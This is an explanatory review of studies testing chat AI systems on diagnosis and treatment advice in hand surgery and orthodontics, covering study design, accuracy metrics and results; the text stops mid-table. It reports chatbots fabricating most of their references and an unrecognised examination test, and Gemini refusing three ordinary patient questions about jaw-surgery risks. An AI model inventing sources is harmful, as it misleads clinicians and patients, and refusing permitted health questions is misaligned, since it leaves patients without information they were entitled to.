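# Generative AI for diagnosis and treatment advice in hand surgery and orthodontics: the evidence, and how to design the comparisons

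## What these studies compare and how they are built

Hand surgery treats injuries and diseases of the hand and wrist, and orthodontics corrects the position of the teeth and jaws. Since 2023, clinicians in both fields have given patient cases to chat systems such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, asked for a diagnosis or treatment advice, and graded the replies against the judgement of specialists, a guideline or a textbook. Most published results concern versions that the companies have since replaced, so a score means little without the name of the system and the date of the test.

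Each of these products runs on a large language model (LLM), a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict which words come next. It answers a question in ordinary language by making that prediction many times. The chat system is the model plus everything the company adds to it, including the window people type into, instructions that users never see and, in some products, a web search. Dashti, Khosraviani and colleagues (2026) distinguish the model from the chat system in *Accuracy of Large Language Models in Answering Dental Examination Questions*. The distinction matters because Microsoft's Copilot gives access to the same family of models as OpenAI's ChatGPT but adds its own search and safety layers, so its answers can differ. Answers also vary within one product, because the program usually picks among likely next words partly at random. Each submission of a question is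 called a run, and two runs of the same question can produce different recommendations.

Many questions in hand surgery and orthodontics have more than one reasonable answer. A patient with carpal tunnel syndrome, where pressure on a nerve at the wrist makes the fingers numb, may reasonably get a night splint, a steroid injection or an operation to release the nerve. For a worn joint at the base of the thumb, surgeons splint, inject, take out a small wrist bone, fuse the joint or replace it. An orthodontist can make room for crowded teeth by widening the dental arch, filing a little enamel from between the teeth or removing some teeth. The choice depends on severity, age, occupation and what the patient wants, and partly on where the clinician trained. Two specialists can disagree about the same patient without either being wrong, which makes it hard to mark a chat system's answer as correct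 or incorrect.

Some of these steps are also irreversible, such as extracting a premolar or fusing a joint. Waiting can do lasting harm too, since thumb muscles that have wasted after years of pressure on the nerve may not recover. In a plain accuracy score, a needless extraction and a splint worn a month too long each count as one error.

### Three tasks

Researchers set chat systems three kinds of task, and success at one is weak evidence of success at the others.

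A knowledge question asks for a fact that is the same for every patient, such as which nerve runs through the carpal tunnel. Metin (2025), whose study appears in the review *Generative Artificial Intelligence-driven orthodontic education practices*, gave 40 true-or-false statements on orthodontics to five chat systems and to 30 dental students, 30 general dentists and 30 orthodontists. ChatGPT-4o came closest to the orthodontists.

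Naming or classifying a condition means assigning a patient to a category. Wang and co-authors, for example, asked GPT-5 to stage and grade periodontitis, a chronic gum disease, in 25 publicly available cases. Dentists have agreed on criteria for the stages, so a wrong classification is usually easy to recognise.

Management advice is a recommendation on what to do for the patient, such as splinting, operating, removing teeth or leaving the condition untreated. *How Well Does ChatGPT-4o Reason?* tests the May 2024 version of ChatGPT-4o on both diagnosis and management advice. Hand surgeons and trainees rated the model's answers on three conditions for diagnostic accuracy, clinical relevance and completeness.

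Clinical tasks build on one another, because a plan based on a wrong diagnosis is usually wrong. Cha, Zhao and Zong (2026) point out in *Large Language Model Performance on Multistep Clinical Cases* that most evaluations score single questions and so miss this dependence. Their own test has 189 cases containing 473 questions. If a system gets each step right 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all three steps of a three-step case right only 73% of the time.

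### From the case to the statistical test

Suppose a team wants to know whether a chat system gives sound advice on removing teeth in teenagers with crowding. The team would follow the same steps as most published comparisons.

The team first writes a set of vignettes, say 40, or draws them from real records. Each vignette is a short description of a patient, with age, complaint, findings and measurements. The system has only what the vignette contains, while an orthodontist in the clinic can examine the child again or ask whether the crowding bothers them.

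The prompt is the text the team submits, here the vignette plus a question such as "Would you extract teeth, and which ones?" A model can answer the same case differently when asked for the single best treatment than when asked for all reasonable options. A careful team opens a new conversation for every case, so that earlier cases do not affect the reply, and submits each prompt several times.

The answer is the text the system returns, often several paragraphs long. Interpreting it later requires knowing which version of which system produced it, and when. Studies usually omit this information. *Large Language Models for Chatbot Health Advice Studies*, by Huo, Boyle and colleagues, reviewed 137 studies from an October 2023 search, 40% of them on surgical topics and 66% on treatment. Only 54 gave the date the researchers queried the system, and 136 gave too little detail to identify the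 version.

To judge the answers, the team needs a reference standard, the answer or set of answers it will treat as correct. This can come from a guideline, a panel of orthodontists, or the treatment the real patient had. *Reporting Guideline for Chatbot Health Advice Studies* (CHART Collaborative, 2025), a checklist for reporting this kind of research, uses the term "ground truth", which fits a biopsy result better than a choice among several accepted treatments.

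Raters, the people who grade the answers, then compare each one with the standard or score it on a scale, for instance from 1 to 5 for completeness. If the study also includes answers from clinicians, the team should hide from the raters who or what wrote each answer, so that their opinion of AI doesn't affect the grade. This is called blinding. Because raters differ, studies report an agreement coefficient, which measures how much they agree beyond chance. A coefficient of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

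The grades then become a score. The simplest is concordance, the share of cases in which the system's recommendation matches the reference standard. For yes-or-no decisions two further numbers are useful. Sensitivity is the share of the "yes" cases that the system also calls "yes", and specificity is the share of the "no" cases that it also calls "no". Say the panel advised extraction in 15 of the 40 teenagers and advised against it in 25, and the team tested two systems:

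| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the panel to extract (15 cases) | 14 | 8 |
| Agrees with the panel not to extract (25 cases) | 18 | 24 |
| Concordance | 80% | 80% |
| Sensitivity | 93% | 53% |
| Specificity | 72% | 96% |

The two systems have the same concordance, but if orthodontists followed system A's advice, seven teenagers would lose teeth that the panel would have kept, compared with one under system B. System B advises against seven extractions that the panel wanted, but the orthodontist can often still revise that decision later.

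The last step is a statistical test, which estimates how often a difference at least as large as the one observed would occur if the systems were equally good. McNemar's test is a common choice when two systems answer the same cases. It uses only the cases that one system got right and the other got wrong.

### Three claims

It takes separate evidence to show that an AI's answers match a standard, that experts approve of them, and that patients fare better with them. Readers often take a single study of this kind as proof of all three.

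A concordance of 80% in the example means that the system and one panel made the same choice in 32 of 40 written cases. A different panel might have produced a different figure from the same answers. High ratings, by contrast, show that the raters found the text acceptable. A surgeon can give full marks to a well-written plan and still treat the patient differently, and raters may score fluent prose higher than its content deserves. Many studies still rely on some form of approval, and 65% of those in the review by Huo and colleagues defined success subjectively.

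Neither kind of evidence involves a patient. To show that a system helps patients, researchers would have to give it to some clinicians or patients, withhold it from others, and track pain, grip strength, the bite or the number of needless operations. They need to measure these outcomes because people may not read good advice, or may misunderstand or reject it. Evidence of this sort is scarce. *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models* (Gong, Bang and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of 761 evaluations of LLMs in medicine, of which only 5% used data from real patient care.

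Recent comparisons in other specialties are more explicit about this limit. *Safety and quality of public chatbots for lung cancer prognostic information* describes its findings as outputs from a defined period of querying and says it provides no evidence on patient outcomes. *A comparative cross-sectional evaluation of generative AI chatbots*, which tested advice on a vaginal infection, also says it draws no conclusions about whether users understand the answers or whether the advice is safe in real use.

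### Examination studies

Examinations are the most convenient material for a comparison because the examiners supply both the questions and the answer key. In hand surgery, the newest result comes from the written test of the European Board of Hand Surgery, which has 300 true-or-false statements and deducts a point for every wrong answer. In *Performance and reliability of large language models*, Güler, Muir and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on it five times each in October and November 2025. GPT-5 Pro came first with 85% correct. Seven of the ten reached 75%, which under the scoring rule equals the 150 points that candidates usually aim for. Earlier, in *Can artificial intelligence pass the written European Board of Hand Surgery exam?*, Mert, Muir and colleagues (2025) reported that three of four chatbots passed. In *Comparative Analysis of ChatGPT-4o and Copilot*, Nieves-López, Kahrizi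 and Aziz used the 2024 self-assessment examination of the American Society for Surgery of the Hand (ASSH). ChatGPT-4o scored 77.5% and Copilot 59.5%, while hand surgeons averaged 76.6%. They also asked both systems for references to support the answers, and 97.5% of ChatGPT-4o's were fabricated.

The dental figures look lower, mainly because they are older. Dashti and colleagues pooled 39 studies found in a search of January 2025, most of them on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and found an average of 63.7% correct. Their prediction interval, the range in which a new study would probably fall, runs from 30% to 92%, so the average is a poor guide to any one test. In 21 of the 39 studies, the researchers had written the questions themselves. *Temporal trends in large language model (LLM) accuracy* (Doubleday, Cheverko and colleagues, 2026) found a clear rise in accuracy over time in a separate set of 27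 articles. For orthodontics alone, *Accuracy of latest large language models in answering multiple choice questions* (Nguyen, Dang and colleagues, 2025) measured accuracy between 58% and 84% across six models in August 2024. By November 2025, GPT-5.1 had answered all 132 radiology questions from the Turkish dental specialisation examination correctly in *Comparative Performance of GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 …* (Keser, Celen and Pekiner, 2026). Keser and colleagues warn that the questions and answer keys are public, so the models may have been trained on them.

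Results may not be comparable even when the questions have a fixed answer key. Keser and colleagues recorded 90% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, while *Comparative diagnostic accuracy of multiple large language models* reports about 20% for "Claude 4.5" on radiology questions from the same Turkish examination. Each question has five options, so random guessing would score about 20%. A gap this wide is more likely to come from how the researchers submitted the questions or recorded the answers than from the model's ability.

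A high examination score does not establish that a model gives good management advice, mainly because examination questions list the options and include a correct one. Clinicians, as Nguyen and colleagues observe, have to draw up the list themselves. The European hand-surgery results give a second reason. The items that were hard for the models included disputed management, and some that nearly all the models missed depended on European practice that differs from North American practice. Repeating the test does not expose such errors. Mistral Medium 3.1 gave almost identical answers in all five runs (an agreement coefficient of 0.979) and got a quarter of the statements wrong each time.

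Abdulhafid, Bingham and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency and Safety of Large Language Models in Dental Clinical Reasoning*, tested the effect of question format directly. They turned ten dental cases into 100 multiple-choice questions and ten open tasks with no answer options, and ran GPT-5 on everything ten times. Multiple-choice accuracy ranged from 64% to 92% depending on the case. Accuracy of the open diagnoses ranged from 0% to 90%, and in five of the ten cases it was at least 50 points below the multiple-choice figure. In six cases, at least 30% of the open answers contained a critical safety error. With ten cases and one model, since replaced, the study cannot show how large the gap is for other systems, but it compares the formats on the same patients, which most other comparisons do not. Gong and colleagues, for instance, report 84–90% on examination-type medical tests and 45–69%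 on tests that imitate practice, but those figures come from different tests with different scoring, so some of the gap may have nothing to do with the models.

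## Findings in hand surgery

Several tests in hand surgery resemble clinical practice more closely than an examination does. Researchers gave a chat system a description of a patient or an X-ray and asked for a diagnosis and treatment advice. The tests are small, and most used models from 2023 and 2024. They also differ in how much of the clinical work the researchers had done before giving the system the case, which probably explains much of the variation in the results.

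### Whether to operate

*AI in Hand Surgery* (Pressman, Borna and colleagues, 2024) provides the clearest figures on whether to operate. On 10 March 2024 the team submitted 68 invented vignettes of hand injuries to ChatGPT-4 and Google's Gemini. They submitted each vignette twice, in separate conversations, which gave 136 answers per model. The prompt included the diagnosis and asked the model to grade the injury by one of 12 published classification systems and to recommend surgical or non-surgical treatment.

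These classification systems sort injuries by severity, pattern or location. The team used only systems that assign a treatment to each grade, and counted that treatment as correct. A board-certified hand surgeon checked the responses.

A correct grade earned two points and a partly correct one earned one, for instance when the system chose the right type of open fracture but the wrong subtype. Gemini graded 96 of the 136 injuries fully correctly (70.6%) and ChatGPT 36 (26.5%). ChatGPT's 36 correct and 19 partly correct answers give a mean of 0.67 points, as the results section reports. The abstract mistakenly gives the mean as 0.87, which is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread. This error makes ChatGPT look closer to Gemini, which had a mean of 1.46, than it was.

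Performance depended heavily on the classification system. Under three of the systems, ChatGPT produced no fully correct grade in 30 attempts, while Gemini got 26 of the same 30 right. Pressman and colleagues suspect that ChatGPT's training text contained little about those three. Both models did badly with the flexor tendon zones, which are numbered sections of the tendons that bend the fingers. ChatGPT placed 3 of 16 injuries in the right zone, and Gemini placed 4.

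The treatment advice was much better. The counts below follow from the rates and totals in the paper:

| | ChatGPT-4 | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Surgery warranted (98 answers): advised surgery | 96 | 87 |
| Surgery warranted: advised against it | 2 | 11 |
| Surgery not warranted (38 answers): advised surgery | 12 | 2 |
| Surgery not warranted: advised against it | 26 | 36 |
| Sensitivity | 98.0% | 88.8% |
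| Specificity | 68.4% | 94.7% |
| Concordance | 89.7% | 90.4% |

ChatGPT and Gemini have almost identical concordance, but they err in opposite directions. ChatGPT recommended an operation in nearly a third of the answers where the injury's grade did not warrant one. Gemini rarely did that, but it advised against surgery in about one in nine of the answers where the patient needed it. Which error is worse depends on the injury. A needless operation can cause infection, scarring and stiffness. A missed one may be caught at the next visit with little harm done, but a tendon torn off the fingertip can retract towards the palm, and a late repair may no longer be possible. Pressman and colleagues do not report which injuries the errors concerned, and a surgeon would need to know that before choosing between the two systems.

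Almost three quarters of the vignettes called for surgery, a much higher share than most clinics see. If only 20 of 100 patients needed an operation and the error rates stayed the same, ChatGPT would recommend about 45 operations, 25 of them needless, and miss almost none that were needed. Gemini would recommend about 22, four of them needless, and miss two.

ChatGPT graded 60% of the injuries wrongly but still matched the recommended treatment in 90%. Neighbouring grades often lead to the same treatment, and the descriptions may have made it obvious which injuries were severe. Recommending surgery for everyone would have matched the recommended treatment in 72%. The 90% is therefore weak evidence that the reasoning behind the advice was sound.

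When the question was repeated, ChatGPT changed its grade for 17 of the 68 vignettes and its advice on surgery for six. Gemini changed its grade for six and its advice on surgery for one. The 136 answers are less informative than answers about 136 different injuries would be, because each injury was asked about twice. Both specificity figures are based on just 19 injuries, the ones that did not warrant surgery, and all 19 were invented cases close to textbook descriptions.

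### When the system has to find the diagnosis

In *Evaluation of a Large Language Model's Ability to Assist*, Kotzur, Singh and colleagues (2024) wrote nine vignettes based on real patients, leaving out the diagnosis. The conditions ranged from trigger finger, in which a finger catches as it bends, to a rare compression of a nerve in the forearm. The researchers asked GPT-4, with training data up to September 2021, to list the likely diagnoses, plan the examination and tests, and set out the treatment. Four hand surgeons graded the answers from 1 to 5 and then met to agree on comments.

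GPT-4 found the diagnosis in seven of the nine cases. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true rates that fit the result) runs from about 45% to 94%. On average, the surgeons rated the correctness of the diagnosis 3.8, the treatment plan 4.3 and the helpfulness of the treatment options 4.4.

GPT-4 scored higher on treatment than on diagnosis, and the order of the questions is a more likely explanation than greater skill at treatment. After GPT-4 gave its diagnoses, the surgeons told it the actual condition and asked how to treat it. One patient, a 50-year-old woman with rheumatoid arthritis, could not straighten her middle finger because the band that holds the tendon in place over the knuckle had ruptured. GPT-4 ranked trigger finger as the most likely diagnosis. When the surgeons suggested a ruptured band, it rated this as less likely, partly because the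 patient reported no injury, although rheumatoid arthritis can cause such a rupture without one. They then asked how to treat a ruptured band and judged the answer reasonable. A clinician who relied on the first reply would have treated her for trigger finger. The high marks for treatment therefore reflect what GPT-4 could write about a condition it had been given, which is close to a test of knowledge.

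GPT-4's advice on tests in the same case was worse. It recommended a test for a different tendon injury and described it incorrectly. It also added a "passive extension test" that the surgeons did not recognise and thought might be fabricated.

Kotzur and colleagues also planted an error in one case. They described a patient with a broken upper arm and signs of radial nerve damage, but placed the numbness in the little, ring and middle fingers. The radial nerve mainly supplies the thumb side of the back of the hand. GPT-4 diagnosed a radial nerve injury, did not point out the mismatch, and listed those three fingers among the areas the nerve supplies. In a real patient, numbness in the little finger could mean that a second nerve was injured. The case still counts among the seven correct diagnoses. One case cannot show how often GPT-4 misses such errors, but few other comparisons in the field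 have tried the method. The team concluded that it could not endorse clinical use.

### Cases where surgeons disagree

In *How Well Does ChatGPT-4o Reason?*, a Swiss team picked three patients for whom surgeons accept more than one operation: a 68-year-old woman with advanced arthritis at the base of the thumb, an athletic 29-year-old man with a fracture of the scaphoid (a small wrist bone) that had failed to heal, and a 54-year-old woman with six months of carpal tunnel symptoms. The team gave ChatGPT-4o all three cases in one conversation, once each, then sent its answers in a survey to hand surgeons and residents through the national society. Of the 300 people invited, 52 completed the survey, and those interested in AI may have been more willing to respond.

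The raters had no answer key. Each judged by personal opinion, on a scale from 1 to 5. The overall means were 2.9 for diagnostic accuracy, 3.5 for clinical relevance and 3.4 for completeness, and the results for the separate cases were:

| Case | Diagnostic accuracy | Clinical relevance | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arthritis at the base of the thumb | 2.9 | 3.8 | 3.4 |
| Unhealed scaphoid fracture | 2.8 | 2.7 | 3.4 |
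| Carpal tunnel syndrome | 2.8 | 3.9 | 3.4 |

These figures do not match the abstract, which names thumb arthritis as the weakest case. In the results, the scaphoid is clearly the weakest, and the whole difference is in clinical relevance. In the discussion, one passage ranks the scaphoid last, while a later one ranks thumb arthritis last and explains why it was so difficult for the model.

A second problem is that the means reported for three extra questions repeat those of the main ratings. These questions asked how clearly the answer justified its choice of treatment, how balanced its comparison of options was, and whether the raters agreed with the recommendation. The repeated means are 2.9 and 2.8 for clarity, 3.8, 2.7 and 3.9 for balance, and 3.4 throughout for agreement. This match is unlikely to be chance, so one set was probably copied from the other, and it is unclear which questions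 the numbers belong to. This may explain why the mean for diagnostic accuracy in the carpal tunnel syndrome case is 2.8 out of 5, even though the team reports that ChatGPT-4o recognised the condition consistently. The figure would make more sense as a rating of how well the model justified its choice of treatment.

The averages would be hard to interpret even without these problems, because the raters barely agreed with one another. Agreement ranged from 0.11 to 0.25 by intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) and from 0.05 to 0.12 by Krippendorff's alpha. Surgeons and residents gave similar marks on average, but the survey could reliably detect only differences of about one point or more on the five-point scale. The written comments are more informative than the scores. Raters found that the answers were well organised but generic, tended to recommend conventional operations, and included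 too little about the individual patient.

Raters also agreed little in *ChatGPT and Claude in Hand Surgery* (Gorgos, Ternell and colleagues, 2025), which put ten questions on common diagnoses to the two systems. Hand surgeons rated the answers without knowing which system had produced them, using QUEST, a published scheme that covers the quality of the information, reasoning, style, safety and trust. Both systems received modest scores with no significant difference between them, and the agreement coefficient (Gwet's AC2) was 0.29. With only ten questions and so much disagreement between raters, the study could easily have missed a real difference, so the result does not show that the two systems are equally good. The abstract gives no model versions, so readers can date the result only by its publication in October 2025. Gorgos and colleagues consider neither system suitable for routine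 use, partly because individual surgeons judged them so differently.

Answering patients' questions is easier than making a treatment decision, since the answers can stay general. In *Evaluating Generative Artificial Intelligence Models' Responses to Questions About Scaphoid Fracture*, Dhanoa, Lafreniere and colleagues (2026) gave 30 such questions to ChatGPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Three orthopaedic and three plastic surgeons, all hand specialists, rated the answers. The two systems scored about the same overall, with ChatGPT ahead on clarity and Gemini ahead on questions of intermediate difficulty. The plastic surgeons gave higher marks than the orthopaedic surgeons, so the raters' background affected the scores. Both systems received their lowest ratings, by a considerable margin, for how their answers compared with an in-person conversation with a clinician. Dhanoa and colleagues still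 see a clinical use for both.

### Reading the X-ray

In all the studies described so far, a clinician had already examined the patient and put the findings into words. Results drop when the system has to work from the image itself. For *Utility of Open Source Artificial Intelligence in the Identification and Surgical Management*, a poster at the 2026 meeting of the American Association for Hand Surgery, Shi, Rich and colleagues (2026) uploaded 111 cases of hand and wrist fractures from Radiopaedia, a public collection of medical images. They asked "ChatGPT (v4.0)", which is not open source despite the title, for the diagnosis, whether the patient needed an operation and, if so, how to perform it. It correctly identified 37 of the 111 fractures (33.3%).

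Hand surgeons looked at the same images for those 37 cases and decided for themselves whether to operate. They agreed with ChatGPT in 27 cases (73%) and with each other in 26 (70%). The comparison covers only the fractures ChatGPT had identified, which were probably the more obvious ones. In the breakdown by bone, a case counts as agreement if at least one surgeon made the same decision, which is a lenient criterion. In about a quarter of all 111 cases, ChatGPT named the fracture and reached a decision that surgeons shared. Like ChatGPT, the surgeons had only the images, without the patient's occupation or an examination of the hand, which may be one reason they differed so often.

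Two further studies used newer models and repeated every question five times. In *Diagnostic Accuracy and Stability of Multimodal Large Language Models*, Güler, Grieb and colleagues (2026) tested models on 65 hand fractures from the same public collection. An answer counted as correct only if it named the right type of fracture. GPT-5 Pro did best, with an average of 64.3%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 56.9%. The other two were far behind, at 38.5% for Mistral Medium 3.1 and 33.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The paper dates the models to November 2024, which cannot be right for GPT-5 Pro. The team accessed the images in December 2025, so the tests probably took place around then.

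Repetition separated two kinds of failure. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 12.3% in its worst run and 55.4% in its best, and a study with a single run could have reported either number. Mistral had an agreement coefficient of 0.88 across its runs, but it was wrong all five times on 34 of the 65 fractures. GPT-5 Pro was right all five times on 34 fractures and wrong all five times on 13. (Some of the percentages for this in the running text differ from the table of counts, but the counts reproduce the average accuracies and are probably the correct ones.)

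Güler and colleagues found that the same Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 81% on the European hand-surgery examination. So a model can answer four in five written statements about hand surgery correctly and still misread two in three X-rays of broken hands. The tests are scored differently, but scoring alone is unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

The newest models in the hand-surgery literature appear in Güler, Kraus and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Hand and Wrist Radiography*. In March 2026 the team submitted X-rays of 50 fractures of the distal radius, the forearm bone at the wrist, to five models. The questions included whether the bone was broken, whether the break ran into the joint, and whether the fragments had shifted. The last two largely decide between a cast and an operation. The accuracies, averaged over five runs, were:

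| Model | Fracture found | Joint involvement | Displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.6% | 54.8% | 69.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.2% | 52.4% | 70.4% |
| ChatGPT 5.3 | 72.0% | 55.6% | 65.2% |
| ERNIE 5.0 | 46.0% | 51.6% | 52.0% |
| Grok 4.1 | 39.6% | 53.6% | 34.8% |

Joint involvement and displacement each had the same correct answer in 31 of the 50 cases, so always giving that answer would have scored 62% on either feature. No model reached 62% on joint involvement, and three passed it by a few points on displacement. Claude Opus 4.6 was very consistent on joint involvement, with an agreement coefficient of 0.78, so it mostly repeated the same errors. These results don't test treatment advice, but advice that starts from the X-ray would depend on both features.

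The first column needs caution because all 50 bones were broken, so a model that reported a fracture in every image would score 100%. Haupt, Weiß and colleagues (2026) show how misleading such a test can be in *Zero-shot multimodal large language models underperform a domain-trained CNN baseline*, which used wrist X-rays of 1,000 children, half of them without a fracture. GPT-4o reported a fracture in 427 of the 500 children who had one and in 428 of the 500 who did not. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro were also close to guessing, with overall accuracies of 50% and 55%. An image-recognition network trained on X-rays from the same collection reached 82%. These three language models are much older than the ones tested in March 2026, and Gemini 3.1 Pro may well be far better at telling a broken wrist from an intact one. Güler and colleagues' test cannot show whether it is, because it included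 no intact wrists.

### What the studies leave untested

Across these studies, chat systems did best when they were given a clinician's diagnosis and asked how the condition is generally managed. They did worse when they had to make the diagnosis themselves, and worst when they had to make it from an image. This ranking is only suggestive, because the models, cases and scoring also differed between tasks. No team has tested the same model on the same patients by giving it first the diagnosis, then the findings alone, then the X-ray.

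Most of the studies also lack a comparison with surgeons. Shi and colleagues asked surgeons for their own decisions, but only on the one-third of cases that ChatGPT had identified. The other studies of treatment advice compared answers with a classification or collected opinions on the answers. A 90% concordance with a classification could therefore be better or worse than a practising hand surgeon would achieve on the same vignettes.

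The largest gap is the age of the models tested. Atkinson and Cuomo (2024) submitted *Enhancing Hand Fracture Care*, their study of ChatGPT and the management of hand fractures, in March 2024. Comparisons on 58 hand fractures and on Dupuytren's disease, which curls the fingers into the palm, used systems such as ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and 2.0, and DeepSeek V3. Among the hand-surgery studies that name their versions, none seems to have tested treatment advice from GPT-5 or any later model. The 2026 models have been tested only on reading X-rays, and several already have successors. Nobody has checked whether a current system still recommends surgery as readily as ChatGPT-4 did in March 2024, or whether it would notice a numb finger that does not fit the diagnosis.

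## Findings in orthodontics

Orthodontists have published more of these comparisons than hand surgeons have, and a few recent ones test models from 2026. *Conversational artificial intelligence compared with orthodontic reference standards for orthodontic information* (Matos, Ferreira and colleagues, 2026) covers 16 studies found in a May 2026 literature search. The chat systems gave coherent answers to routine questions but did worse on treatment planning and on advice for individual patients. Matos and colleagues rated the certainty of this evidence as very low. The newest systems studied date from 2024, so the conclusions apply to an earlier generation of models.

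### Answers to clinical and patients' questions

Some orthodontic questions have an answer in published research that holds for most patients, which makes the replies fairly easy to mark. Makrygiannakis, Giannakopoulos and Kaklamanos (2024), in *Evidence-based potential of generative artificial intelligence large language models in orthodontics*, put ten clinical questions to four systems, once each and without follow-up. They prepared the reference answers from consensus statements and systematic reviews. Two orthodontists marked the replies from 0 to 10 against these answers, seeing only a letter in place of each system's name, and marked them again four weeks later. Microsoft's Bing Chat averaged 7.1, ChatGPT with GPT-4 4.7, Google's Bard 4.6 and ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 3.8. (One sentence in the results puts Bing last, but the paper's own table contradicts it.)

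Bing's lead over GPT-4 was more than twice as large as GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5, but only the smaller lead was statistically significant (p = 0.011, against p = 0.073 for the larger). The test compares two systems question by question, so a small advantage on nearly every question is more likely to be significant than a large advantage on only some. Bing's marks ranged from 2.3 to 10. With ten questions and six pairs of systems, none of the differences would remain significant after correcting for the number of tests.

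Bing Chat also ran on GPT-4, but Microsoft had added a live web search, which probably explains part of its lead. Web search can't be the whole explanation, because Bard also had it and scored no better than GPT-4 without it.

Bhamra and Jathanna (2026) found a similar pattern in a later study with the same design, *Comparative Analysis of Generative AI Language Models in Orthodontics*. They put ten questions to the free versions of Perplexity (a search engine that writes an answer and cites its sources), iASK (a similar service) and ChatGPT with GPT-4o mini. Perplexity averaged 7.2 out of 10, iASK 5.4 and ChatGPT 5.2. Perplexity also had the highest average across the four marking criteria on every question. ChatGPT fell furthest behind on how to treat a posterior crossbite (upper back teeth biting inside the lower ones) and on whether removing wisdom teeth affects crowding later in life.

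The grading is a weak point. The two authors marked the answers themselves, and one of them had also put the questions to the systems. They replaced the systems' names with numbers, but Perplexity's answers often contained references, so a rater could probably recognise them. The free version of Perplexity passes questions to different models, possibly including GPT-4o mini, so the scores can be used to compare the products but not to rank the models behind them.

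In *Exploring LLM-based chatbot effectiveness in answering questions*, Smyth and Tsichlaki (2026) asked ChatGPT-4o, Copilot and Gemini 2.5 Flash 20 questions on 1 August 2025 about the risks and benefits of orthognathic treatment, which combines braces with jaw surgery. Copilot ran on GPT-4o at the time, so comparing it with ChatGPT helps separate the effect of the product from that of the model. Copilot's answers were about as accurate as ChatGPT's (4.6 against 4.5 out of 5), but they scored higher on a scale for the transparency and trustworthiness of health information (4.2 against 2.6). The product seems to have affected how easily a reader could check an answer more than whether the answer was right.

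Gemini averaged 4.1 for accuracy, mainly because it refused to answer three questions about risks, and Smyth and Tsichlaki gave refusals the lowest mark. Without those three questions, its average would be about 4.6, level with the others. Smyth and Tsichlaki acknowledge that refusing may be appropriate safety behaviour. A low mark for usefulness is fair, because a patient who asks about swelling after jaw surgery gets no answer, but it does not show that Gemini gave wrong information.

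In *Domain-Specific vs. General-Purpose Large Language Models in Orthodontics*, Aksakallı, Giray and Temel (2026) tested AlimGPT, a system they built on GPT-4 Turbo that searches a fixed library instead of the open web. Before each answer, it retrieves relevant passages from 25 orthodontic textbooks and a database of recent papers and adds them to the prompt, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. Four orthodontists rated its answers to 14 questions alongside those of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Llama 3, without knowing which system wrote each answer.

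AlimGPT averaged 6.4 out of 7 for reliability and 6.2 for usefulness. After correction for multiple comparisons, it scored significantly higher than GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama on usefulness, and significantly higher than Gemini and Llama on reliability. Its lead over GPT-4o on reliability was not significant, and no two systems differed significantly on either of two other scales for the quality of health information. The developers wrote the questions and tested their own product. They did not test GPT-4 Turbo without the library, so the study cannot show how much the library contributed.

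#### Compared with clinicians and with search engines

*Reliability of Large Language Model-Based Chatbots Versus Clinicians as Sources of Information* (2025) compares chatbots' and clinicians' answers to eight yes-or-no questions about malocclusion (teeth that do not meet properly). This comparison is useful because high marks for a chatbot's answer alone don't tell us whether a dentist would have answered differently. An Italian team collected answers from 284 general dentists and 174 orthodontists through Facebook. They put the same questions to ChatGPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Copilot and DeepSeek 20 times over several days.

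The chatbots hardly changed their answers between attempts, and on seven of the eight questions these differed significantly from the clinicians' answers. That finding is less informative than it looks. A program that gives the same reply every time will differ statistically from a group of dentists split 60 to 40, whichever reply is right. The content of the answers is more telling:

- **Wisdom teeth:** the chatbots supported the idea that erupting wisdom teeth crowd the front teeth. Most dentists in both groups rejected it, and the evidence for it is weak.
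- **Posture:** the chatbots linked malocclusion to body posture, as did 61% of general dentists but only 47% of orthodontists.
- **Jaw-joint disorders:** the chatbots linked these to malocclusion as well, as did 55% of general dentists and 26% of orthodontists.

Two orthodontists rated the chatbots' explanations, and those on posture and the jaw joint received a median score of 1 out of 5. Online material often attributes jaw-joint pain to the bite, and may be the source of the models' claim. A patient misled by a chatbot might ask for braces to cure the pain, or have healthy wisdom teeth removed to prevent crowding.

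In *Comparing large language models and search engine responses to common orthodontic questions*, Ren and Sun (2026) compared models with search engines, which many patients would otherwise use. On 22 December 2024 they put 45 patients' questions, in Chinese, to five models and took the top result from Google, Bing and Baidu. Four experts rated the texts without knowing where they came from. The median quality rating was 4.0 out of 5 for the models and 3.5 for the search engines.

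Much of the advantage came from the stronger models. GPT-4o scored 4.25, while the Chinese models Kimi and ERNIE Bot each scored 3.5, no better than the search engines. The set-up also favoured the models. Ren and Sun instructed them to answer as an orthodontic specialist, accurately and clearly, in about 125 words, but used only the first result from each search engine, although people who search usually look at more than one.

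Professionals gave all of these marks, and patients may judge the same text differently. In a 2024 study by Kurt, which *Generative Artificial Intelligence-driven orthodontic education practices* summarises, patients rated ChatGPT-4's answers higher than orthodontists did.

### Measuring and classifying

Much of an orthodontist's daily diagnostic work is calculation and classification with one correct result. *Accuracy and Consistency of Frontier LLMs on Orthodontic Diagnostic Tasks*, a preprint from May 2026, covers four such tasks. Bolton analysis compares the total width of the lower teeth with that of the upper teeth, because a mismatch prevents the two rows from fitting together. Space analysis compares the room the teeth need with the room available in the dental arch. The dental health component of the Index of Orthodontic Treatment Need sorts patients into five grades by their most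 severe feature. Cephalometric interpretation means reading the angles and distances on a side-view X-ray of the head.

The researchers wrote 50 items for each of the four tasks and gave all 200 to ChatGPT 5.4, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.6. Each model ran in its reasoning mode, in which it works through a problem before answering, and answered every item four times. Two raters counted an answer as correct only if it matched the reference exactly.

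| Model | Accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.0% | 96.4–99.9% |
| Gemini 3 | 95.5% | 91.6–98.1% |
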